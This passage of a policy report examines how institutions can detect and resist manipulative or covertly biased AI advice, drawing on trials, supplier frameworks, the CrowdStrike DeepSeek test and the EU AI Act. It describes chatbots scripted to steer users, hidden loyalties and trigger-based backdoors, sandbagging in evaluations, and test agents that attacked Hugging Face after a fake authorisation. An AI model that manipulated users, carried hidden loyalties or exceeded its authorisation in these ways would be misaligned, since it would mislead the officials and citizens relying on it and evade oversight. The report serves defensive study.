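In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to measure how far physicians accept wrong advice from ChatGPT. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers gave half the physicians access to sound recommendations and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

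In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, blinded graders gave an average score of 84.9% to physicians who received sound AI recommendations and 73.3% to those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a margin of error from 8 to 20. If the whole unadjusted gap came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, physicians scored about 23 points lower on those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may have avoided the errors because they didn't use it.

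The course clearly did not make these physicians immune to flawed advice, but it may still have helped them. Both groups had taken it, so comparing them doesn't show how untrained physicians would have done. Measuring the course's effect would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each split between sound and flawed advice.

Knowing the subject gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A grants officer's years with neighbourhood groups may protect her at least as well as a lesson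 about AI, although even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong.

### A three-minute lesson

In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) tested a much shorter course on 151 American adults recruited online. Half read a three-minute lesson that told them to pause at urgent requests, confirm important information through another channel, ask who benefits if they believe it, and write down how they checked. The others read a lesson of the same length on passwords, updates and backups. On the same 18-question test afterwards, the first group scored 65.28% and the second 57.41%, a difference of 7.87 percentage points that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0017).

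Some questions showed a claim beside a picture of its source, which is close to what an official does when checking a summary. One claim gave the length of a yearly list of women in AI ethics as 50 names, but the pictured page gave it as 100. On that question, 51% of people who had just read the lesson answered correctly, against 37% of the comparison group. Across all questions of this type, the trained group was right 54% of the time, even though they had just read that they must check information.

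The experiment shows little about how people would behave at work. Participants only said what they would do, and they answered minutes after the lesson, with no later test. Some of the gain may come from recognising the lesson's advice in the answers. The lesson recommends checking through a different channel, and the best response to an email in which the chief executive asks for gift cards was to check with her in person or through official channels. Aydin alone designed both the lesson and the test.

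Aydin's own example of an attack shows a weakness in the advice to consult a second source. On Monday a researcher gets an email from a supposed colleague about a new finding, on Wednesday a newsletter reports something similar, and on Friday a conference invites her to speak about it. One attacker is behind all three, so checking the email against the newsletter leaves her more convinced. The agent that invented several supporters for its malicious code relied on the same mistake of treating one attacker's messages as independent sources. The lesson's advice to use official contact details works better here, since the attacker does not choose them.

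Phishing training, which is similar, had little effect in one workplace study. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated scam emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. The training lowered the rate at which employees fell for the emails by only 1.7 percentage points.

### A warning in the middle of the conversation

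Software can warn people when they need it, at a point when they may have forgotten their training. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a separate language model reads each reply from a chatbot. If it suspects manipulation, an animated dog beside the chat barks and shows a question for the user to think about. The tool looks for flattery, brand favouritism, claims to human feelings or memories, topics slipped in unasked, and encouragement of harmful choices.

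The researchers tested it on 150 American adults, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. They had instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants in 10 of its 28 replies. For example, it described one hotel warmly but gave only one plain sentence to a neighbouring hotel that was cheaper and better rated. The researchers measured whether participants noticed the manipulation by letting them flag replies they found manipulative, and measured their decisions by counting how often they took the option the chatbot was pushing. Each row of the table describes 30 people.

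| Help that participants received | Manipulative replies they flagged | Steered recommendations they followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing their own example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning had a statistically significant effect on decisions. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got that warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that requiring a written reply would protect people best, because such obstacles had reduced over-reliance in some earlier experiments. The written reply did no better than the warning and perhaps worse, though the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance.

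None of the four versions reliably helped people notice manipulation, and 80% of all participants flagged nothing. This is partly because flagging is an imperfect measure, since someone whose dog has just barked at a reply has little reason to flag it too. But the groups also did not differ in their later ratings of how much manipulation they had met. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite mismatch, in which shoppers who correctly saw that an assistant was steering them still often picked the promoted product. An institution that tests its staff only on spotting tricks could therefore overestimate or underestimate its protection.

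The warning tool also flagged innocent replies. In the group that could dismiss its warnings, it raised about four false alarms per person over 18 neutral replies and missed about one of the ten manipulative ones, judged against the researchers' script. Roughly a third of its alarms were false. That share would be far higher in an office where manipulation is rare. If one reply in 100 were manipulative and the tool's error rates stayed the same, then over 1,000 replies it would catch about nine of the ten manipulative ones and raise about 224 false alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

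The stakes were also imaginary. Nobody paid for the hotel or had to defend the presentation to colleagues.

### Showing people the adviser's tactics

*DISARM* warns chatbot users of possible manipulation and explains how it might work. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, its designers, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), had 488 American adults seek advice from a chatbot on a topic they had chosen, such as managing money. The chatbot had a concealed, harmful aim, such as nudging them towards risky investments. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a compulsory notice after the chatbot's third reply that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect message named the type of pressure. A click highlighted the phrase, explained how it might work on the reader and named the aim it might serve.

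Participants rated their agreement with a harmful belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing, and those warned by DISARM moved 3.3 points. The warned group also rated the chatbot's intentions and ethics much lower, but their stated intention to follow its advice fell less than those ratings. Smith and colleagues did not observe what participants did afterwards, so the experiment is strong evidence about beliefs but weaker evidence about decisions.

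After the conversation, the researchers told both groups what the chatbot had been trying to do. People without DISARM then lowered their opinion of the advice, often more sharply than those who had seen its warnings during the conversation, but they still rated the advice higher. If that holds for officials, a city that later learns its supplier's system had a hidden loyalty can't fully undo the effect on its staff just by telling them.

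DISARM had no false alarms to count because the chatbot planned each tactic before writing, and the interface read the plan. No institution will have that advantage. A separate AI system that saw only the text agreed with human judges hardly more than would be expected by chance, and the two human judges agreed with each other only moderately. Manipulation in ordinary text remains difficult to find, even for people who have defined it carefully.

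Smith and colleagues also didn't test the notice without the explanations that followed it, so a plain message that the chatbot might be manipulative could have produced most of the effect.

Warned participants seldom confronted the chatbot. They offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages, argued with the substance of the advice in 28%, and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. People who went along more often moved further towards the chatbot's aim, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start. Participants asked for the other side of the question in only 5.5% of messages. Institutions could easily teach staff to do this, and it would have helped the analysts in Anthropic's trial.

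### What organisations should teach and record

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, offer a training plan for people who review and design AI systems, including policymakers and members of research ethics committees. Trainees learn to find ethical problems in a project, connect each one to a recognised requirement such as human oversight, choose a practical measure, and weigh measures that conflict. The three-hour session starts with half an hour of theory, then groups of up to seven spend 90 minutes on a realistic case and defend their choices to the others.

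The trainees work with a list of measures that are organisational, technical or both. Under Measure 27, an organisation responds to "unacceptable manipulative practices" with corrective action, a redesign or limits on using the system. This makes someone responsible for acting when staff report manipulation, which training staff to spot it does not. Applying the measure also depends on the organisation having decided which practices are unacceptable. A city could set some limits in advance, for example by deciding to suspend any system that invents deadlines.

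Prégent and Grinbaum see a trade-off in keeping logs, which make it easier to hold people to account but also collect private information. An official who knows that her manager can read every question she asks a chatbot may stop asking awkward ones. Aydin's lesson suggests a narrower log of what staff checked, which sources they used and when. For a grant file, that could be two lines: "Phoned the league's treasurer on the number in the charity register, 3 May. Accounts match." If the note is missing, a colleague can also see that the checks may not have been done.

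In early sessions, participants found it hard to match a problem to the requirement it involved. This finding can help trainers decide where to spend more time, but it does not show whether trainees later make better decisions. That question matters to any organisation legally required to teach AI literacy.

### Judges, civil servants and intelligence analysts

Training for judges lags behind their use of AI. In a UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors and other legal professionals published in 2024, 44% had used tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. UNESCO runs an online course on AI and the rule of law. Enrolment in such a course does not show whether a judge would catch a one-sided summary.

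Experience of a scandal, rather than training, may have made Dutch civil servants more alert to biased advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that Dutch participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The Netherlands had just gone through the childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that this had made officials more alert. They could not test that explanation because every civil servant had lived through the scandal.

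Intelligence services have tested training more directly, though mostly against errors of judgement unrelated to AI. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel and colleagues found that analysts who had just learned a standard method for comparing rival hypotheses were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not. Carey Morewedge and colleagues had better results in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), where a single computer game or video reduced biases that matter in intelligence analysis, and much of the gain remained at least two months later. The games, which gave people practice and personal feedback, worked better than the videos.

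Such training can also improve decisions when people do not know they are being tested. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave graduate students a business case that seemed unrelated to their earlier training. Trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis. A course on AI advice that copied this design would have staff practise on flawed recommendations, tell them what they missed, and test them weeks later with planted files.

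### Do warnings make people distrust good advice?

A warning could succeed simply by making people reject everything. Suppose officers receive 200 recommendations, of which 20 are flawed. Before a course they accept 95% of the sound ones and 70% of the flawed ones, and so make 9 + 14 = 23 wrong decisions. Afterwards they accept 85% and 50%, and make 27 + 10 = 37. They now catch more flaws and decide worse overall. If *p* is the share of flawed recommendations and each one matters *w* times as much as a sound one, training pays only when

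*p* × *w* × (fall in acceptance of flawed advice) > (1 − *p*) × (fall in acceptance of sound advice)

In this example, a flawed recommendation has to matter more than 4.5 times as much as a sound one.

The two experiments with warning tools can't show whether users learned to tell good advice from bad or just became suspicious of everything, because neither included an honest chatbot and the compliance figures for AI Watchdog cover only the steered recommendations. Smith and colleagues found that trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups by the end. The warned group's trust fell further on only one of four questions, which asked whether assistants have their users' interests at heart. Meeting a manipulative chatbot, or hearing about it afterwards, seems to have reduced trust more than the warnings did.

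Broader research is fairly reassuring. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which teaching people about misleading techniques in advance helped them tell reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. Most such studies concern news and social media posts, where a reader loses nothing by rejecting an item, whereas an official who rejects a sound recommendation has to do the work herself.

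People can ignore good AI advice even when no one has warned them about it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well alone, and other work suggesting that AI support helps more when it comes with training. However, a little knowledge may lead people to trust AI too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore lead sceptical staff to rely on AI too much.

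*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, provides the best evidence that people can become more careful without becoming suspicious of everything. Again, three of six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers computed from the opinions of three other AI models. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher across the six cases, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The score covered both sound and flawed cases, so they gained more by catching errors than they lost by rejecting any good advice. The traffic light showed them which cases to check, which a general warning can't do. But the researchers had planted the errors, and three other models can easily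 disagree with a mistake that none of them would make, whereas the light could well be green for a mistake that all the models share.

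## What should an institution demand of suppliers and test for itself?

Trained staff and warning tools can only work on the text in front of an official, so they do little against a lean, which shows only across many files. An institution can also ask its supplier for promises and evidence, and test the system itself.

### What suppliers promise in public

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses a threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. The company must then argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body reviews the case before release. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the threshold in September 2025. The current edition, from April 2026, still labels it exploratory because research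 on the subject is young.

The threshold concerns people who misuse a model to do large-scale harm, so a model that quietly favours sports clubs in a city's grant files would not reach it. DeepMind's own staff decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and outsiders can't check their decision. Staff may also count a model's risk as acceptable partly because rivals' public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards. The company aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it makes no such offer to ordinary customers. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

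In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

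Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks to research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, but because of hacking, not persuasion. OpenAI's choice to drop persuasion is easier to defend from a city's point of view than from a nation's. A bias that shifts grant decisions by a few percentage points will never kill thousands of people, so a framework for catastrophes would not catch it, though rules for everyday behaviour might.

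OpenAI sets out those rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI told the model never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counted selective emphasis as steering. It reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values. One is honesty about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America summarises in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice.

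Anthropic makes comparable promises in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to have no hidden agendas, to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and to protect their independent thinking. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could add up across a society. The same worry applies to four hundred cities using one model.

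Anyone can read these documents and compare editions, but reading them doesn't show how a model behaves. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and concedes that current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition. Objectivity is also only the default in OpenAI's rules. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a set perspective. A software company that builds a grants assistant on the model counts as a developer, so it could make the assistant favor one side without the city knowing. Anthropic's researchers did much the same in their trial when they told Claude which method to argue for.

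### Hidden loyalties

A supplier, a rogue employee or a foreign intelligence service might go further and give the model itself a hidden loyalty. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), ranks such tampering by sophistication. The lowest level is a general political slant, and the next is a model that misbehaves only when a particular cue appears. The most serious case is a model that pursues its patron's interests across many situations without any cue. IAPS judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence for this, but thought they might soon develop them.

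IAPS worries least about a general slant because standard tests detect it relatively easily. That is plausible for opinions about a government or a party, where testers know what to ask, but less reassuring for a city, because nobody publishes a standard test for whether a model undervalues bereavement groups.

The institute proposes four defences:

- Developers secure the computers on which they build and run models, with strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats.
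- They audit training data, filter out poisoned material and keep records of where the data came from.
- Auditors examine the finished model, both by probing its behaviour and by looking for malicious patterns in its internal workings.
- Whoever runs the system assumes that the other defences may have failed, and monitors it in use so as to block harmful actions.

A city can do the fourth for itself and part of the third. It depends on the supplier for the rest, although it can ask to see an independent auditor's report. IAPS considers all four underdeveloped and doubts that market incentives will fix this, so even an honest supplier may have little evidence to show. Even a clean audit can't prove that an AI has no hidden loyalty. Salfeld-Nebgen's signed evidence helps here because it limits what a disloyal agent can do, even if nobody knows the agent is disloyal.

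### A coding model and the groups it served worse

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which reports a test for a hidden difference in treatment. Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 50 programming tasks and varied a few irrelevant words about who the code was for. They tried 121 wordings and ran each task five times per wording. Another language model then scored the code for security flaws. On 85 sample answers, that model had agreed with a human expert 91% of the time about which code was vulnerable.

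When requests mentioned no customer, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western model in the same condition. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Its code was also significantly less secure when requests mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong religious movement, and it refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong. It sometimes worked out a full plan for the task before refusing.

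CrowdStrike's headline figure of "up to 50%" is a relative increase, and the absolute rise in the Tibet example is about eight percentage points. Part of that rise may be chance, because each wording produced only 250 answers. Even if no wording had any effect, chance could push the worst of the 121 wordings to around 25%. The request also changed both the type of customer and the place. Better evidence is that several wordings about the same few groups pointed the same way, and that a smaller version of the model often showed stronger effects.

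The dispute is mainly about the cause. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules. CrowdStrike itself thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Communist Party values may have taught it negative associations with these groups, which then affected unrelated work, but says it lacks the information to be sure. An opinion article in the Cypriot newspaper Philenews adds that a model trained on the Chinese internet could absorb hostility towards Uyghurs without anyone intending it.

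Knowing which explanation is right would not help the customers who received worse code. They also could not have noticed the difference from their own work, because each customer sees only the code it receives. The difference appeared only when someone sent the same task on behalf of different groups.

### Testing for a lean

A city can borrow that method. Suppose a sister company of its AI supplier sells grant-management software, and the city wants to know whether the system favours that company's bids. The city prepares files that each contain two comparable bids, then tosses a coin to decide which bid carries the sister company's name, changing nothing else. If the system ignores the name, it will recommend the named bid about half the time, even if one bid in each file is better.

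The number of files needed depends on how small a lean the city wants to find. If the system picks the named bid with probability *p*, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the lean when the number of files is

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

| Lean towards the named bid | Files needed |
|---|---|
| 70:30 | 47 |
| 60:40 | 194 |
| 55:45 | 783 |
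| 52.5:47.5 | about 3,140 |

Halving the lean roughly quadruples the number of files needed to detect it, so the choice of files matters. If one bid is plainly better in half the files, the name will make no difference there, and a 60:40 lean in the close cases will look like 55:45 overall. The city would then need 783 files to detect the lean, instead of 194 close ones.

An institution can reduce the amount of testing further by running every file twice, with the name on a different bid each time, and counting the files in which the recommendation changes. Suppose that, in 100 files, the recommendation follows the name in 11 and moves away from it in one. The system has then picked the named bid in only 110 of the 200 runs, or 55%. But if the name had no effect, at least 11 of the 12 changes would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

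The test has to resemble real use, because a model may answer a tester differently from the people it normally talks to, as ChatGPT did in the donation experiment. A city should run the files through its own set-up, with the usual standing instructions, from an ordinary staff account. CrowdStrike gives similar advice and warns against relying on generic benchmarks.

### What the test misses

A matched test can only detect bias towards an interest that the testers thought to vary. CrowdStrike's researchers acknowledge that they chose political biases partly because these were easy to anticipate. Few people would think to test, for example, whether a system treats groups with a paid secretary differently from groups without one.

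A bias confined to one topic can also be hard to detect in the overall results. Suppose the system always favours the named bid in contracts for youth sport, which make up 5% of the files, and is neutral elsewhere. Overall it picks the named bid 52.5% of the time, and the city would need thousands of files to notice. Six close files from youth sport alone, all decided for the named bid, would have been enough. But if the city tests 20 topics separately at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, so it should repeat any alarming result on fresh files.

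Some biases depend on who is asking. According to the Philenews article, suppliers can easily vary answers by language, location or account details, so a test by the IT department may not show the answers a councillor gets. A capable model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance in evaluations among the risks it researches. Mixing the test files with ordinary work makes them harder to recognise.

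Counting recommendations does not detect bias in the text around them. A system could recommend each bid equally often and still describe one company's weaknesses in a footnote and its rival's in the first line. Officials who rate the summaries without knowing which name was real could catch some of this, but it would cost much more per file.

### When the adviser is another AI system

A city's agent may soon receive advice from a bidder's agent, with no official reading the exchange. An attack by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how this could go wrong. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems. Another then posted "GO" on their shared message board with an invented six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

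In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how well six recent models resist such pressure. Each model worked as an agent on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choosing the best deal among listings that included a scam, and picking the one code change that fixed a security flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as an adviser and sent a suggestion at every step. The researchers gave the adviser the right answer and told it either to help or to mislead.

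Without an adviser, the agents succeeded in about 71% of tasks. The table gives the averages with one, calculated from the published changes.

| How the agent treated the advice | Adviser misleads | Adviser helps |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| A warning that the advice might be manipulative | 49% | 76% |
| A procedure that evaluates the advice separately | 67% | 74% |

The agents had some ability to recognise bad advice, but they tended not to assess advice unless asked. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action on a scale from −1 to 1, they gave misleading suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. Doing well at a task without advice did not reliably predict resistance to bad advice, and resistance in one task did not carry over to another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, lost 75 percentage points in the website task and only 10 in the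 code task.

The procedure in the last row resembles judgement first. One query extracts the action the adviser suggests. A second estimates the value of that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third asks what the agent would do on its own. A formula combines the answers and reduces the weight given to an adviser whose suggestions keep scoring badly.

But the procedure performs about as well as an agent that receives no advice, because it throws away most of the good advice along with the bad. Compared with no protection, it raises the average success rate only if about a third of the advice is malicious. If one adviser in 20 is malicious, the procedure is worthwhile only if falling for sabotage matters about nine times as much as missing a useful tip. That may well be true of a large contract. For routine work, a city could get much the same protection more cheaply by barring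 bidders' agents from sending its own agent free-form advice.

The experiment was small, with four website tasks and ten of every other kind, and every adviser ran on the same model. It also gave the misleading adviser the right answer, which a real saboteur might not have. Still, all six models did worse with the misleading adviser, so the direction of the result is hard to dismiss.

### What to put in the contract

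A contract can address several of these weaknesses. No trial shows which terms protect decisions, so the case for them rests on the failures described so far.

A test for lean covers only the version of the model tested. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice before changing the model or its standing instructions, and let the city stay on the old version until it has rerun its tests. If preparing a matched file takes 15 minutes, 194 files take about 49 hours, but the city can then reuse them for little more than the cost of computing. The city also needs the supplier to promise not to train on the files, since a model trained on them may pass the test without being any fairer.

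Access to logs matters most when something has gone wrong. The city should keep its own copy of what officials typed, which documents the system read, what it returned and which version was running. The supplier should have to hand over its own records on request and report incidents within days. Philadelphia's police had to wait 81 days to hear from Anthropic about its model's false tip.

The contract should also require the supplier, and any software company between it and the city, to disclose the standing instructions they have given the system. They should declare, as a human consultant would, whether they or their affiliates profit from anything the system might recommend. The city can then treat an undisclosed interest as a breach of contract without proving what the model intended.

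A city that already runs some files through a second supplier's system can leave its main supplier and still read three hundred reports. It can also send files to an official when the two systems disagree. The systems may agree on a wrong answer, though, because models from different companies share many mistakes.

A small city may get none of this, because large suppliers offer standard terms and don't need its business. Cities could bargain together and share their test files and results. But if they all bought the same model, any bias in it would affect all of them, so they would do better to buy together from at least two suppliers.

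### Who answers for the system

These terms help only if somebody acts on them. A notice that the model has changed, for example, does no good if nobody reads it. The city should make one official responsible for each system. That official should keep the test files, rerun the tests after every change and be able to suspend the system without asking the department that relies on it.

That official should not be the person who chose the supplier, because that person would have to admit a mistake to report a lean. Albania has a sharper version of this problem, since the agency that built its AI minister also oversees it. The official also should not become what Green warned about, someone to blame when a faulty tool does harm. It is fair to hold the official responsible for the system only if the city provides the time, access and authority to act on what the tests find. In a small city hall,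 an auditor might do this work one day a week, and should report the results directly to the council.

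## What do laws and official rules require?

A city official in charge of an AI system needs to know what the law requires of the city, its supplier and anyone who tries to influence it. Legislators wrote the newer AI laws mainly to protect people whom a system might harm. Much older rules of public law determine who may make a decision and what they must consider. Neither set of rules mentions decision integrity, but both protect parts of it.

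### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices outright. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, this ban applies only when four conditions are all met.

The rule applies only if someone sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it, so it covers both suppliers and deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use AI systems in their work.

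The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Nobody has to have intended this, because a system can learn such techniques from its training data. The ban therefore avoids the difficulty philosophers have with unplanned manipulation. But the European Commission would excuse incidental manipulation if the supplier took suitable precautions. It would also usually excuse invented facts if the supplier warned users about them and did not intend the system for sensitive uses such as health or elections. For example, the ban would probably not cover a chatbot that makes up a football fixture.

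The technique must aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect. It must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission considers a decision informed only if the person knows the available options and how the system might affect their behaviour. A briefing that hides an option could therefore qualify even if every sentence in it is true, since the Commission borrows from consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead. Honest persuasion remains lawful, but the Commission expects persuaders to be open about the system's objectives. Anthropic's researchers did not tell the analysts that their agents favoured one side.

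Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or be reasonably likely to.

### Does a distorted decision count as harm?

The harm condition in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation excludes most decisions steered by AI. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they can recover. The list does not include an institution's loss of control over its decisions. *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, mentions impaired autonomy but ties the ban to likely significant harm to matters such as health or finances.

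Harm to people who never used the system also counts. If a system manipulates officials into ending home care for 40 disabled people, those people may suffer significant harm. If it turns councillors against 300 neighbourhood groups and each group loses £500, the harm is probably too small to be significant. If it deceives councillors into continuing a useful programme, there may be no harm, and the deception would then be lawful under this article.

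It is less clear whether the ban applies when only the institution loses money. A city that overpays for a contract might argue that it is a "person", since the wording on harm does not specify human beings. But in its guidelines, the Commission describes the ban as protecting individuals and wants it read narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines. The guidelines are not binding, and as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning.

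Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

### Human oversight from December 2027

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, policing and deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. Under Article 14, the supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system recommends decisions.

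Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it seems dangerous. Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people, they must tell those people.

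These duties would give reviewers some of the time and standing they often lack. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, as the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course showed. Neither article requires a city to measure how many bad recommendations its reviewers catch.

Many systems that steer institutions also fall outside the list. The entry on public benefits concerns individual people's eligibility, so systems that advise a council on whether to continue a whole grants programme, or that score neighbourhood groups, are probably not high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does preparatory work for an assessment and does not profile individuals. That exemption is awkward because preparatory work can be enough to settle a decision.

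None of the oversight duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them.

| Rule | Position after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Has applied since 2 February 2025, unchanged |
| AI literacy | Applies now, in a weaker form |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
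| High-risk systems in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market | By 2 August 2030 |

A benefits system that a supplier first sells in November 2027 could therefore operate without the high-risk duties until August 2030, unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Commission reopened the law before its most important duties had started, instead of providing guidance and enforcement staff. Both arguments may be fair. A supplier can hardly prove compliance with standards that don't exist, but the delay means nobody will learn for another year whether the oversight rules work.

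The amendments also softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which covers every deployer, including a city whose systems are not high-risk. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. An annual training video would arguably satisfy this duty, even if staff still couldn't recognise a slanted briefing after watching it.

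A new Article 4a makes it easier to test for discriminatory bias. It lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose if no other data will do and strict safeguards apply, but it does not require them to test.

### Manipulation in the code of practice

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, on how to meet them. The code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

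The code's definition of harmful manipulation includes strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A minister or a central bank's committee would count as a high-stakes decision-maker, so the code comes closer than Article 5 to protecting institutions. OpenAI has signed the code and so agreed to assess this risk in Europe, although it no longer tracks it under its own framework for severe risks.

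Companies that sign the code report their assessments to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The code also concerns what a model could do to a society, so a model could pass every assessment and still undervalue bereavement groups. Companies can decline to sign, but the Act's underlying duties still bind them. The European Parliament and Council say in the preamble to their amendments that such codes have limited legal effect.

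### Guidance for governments

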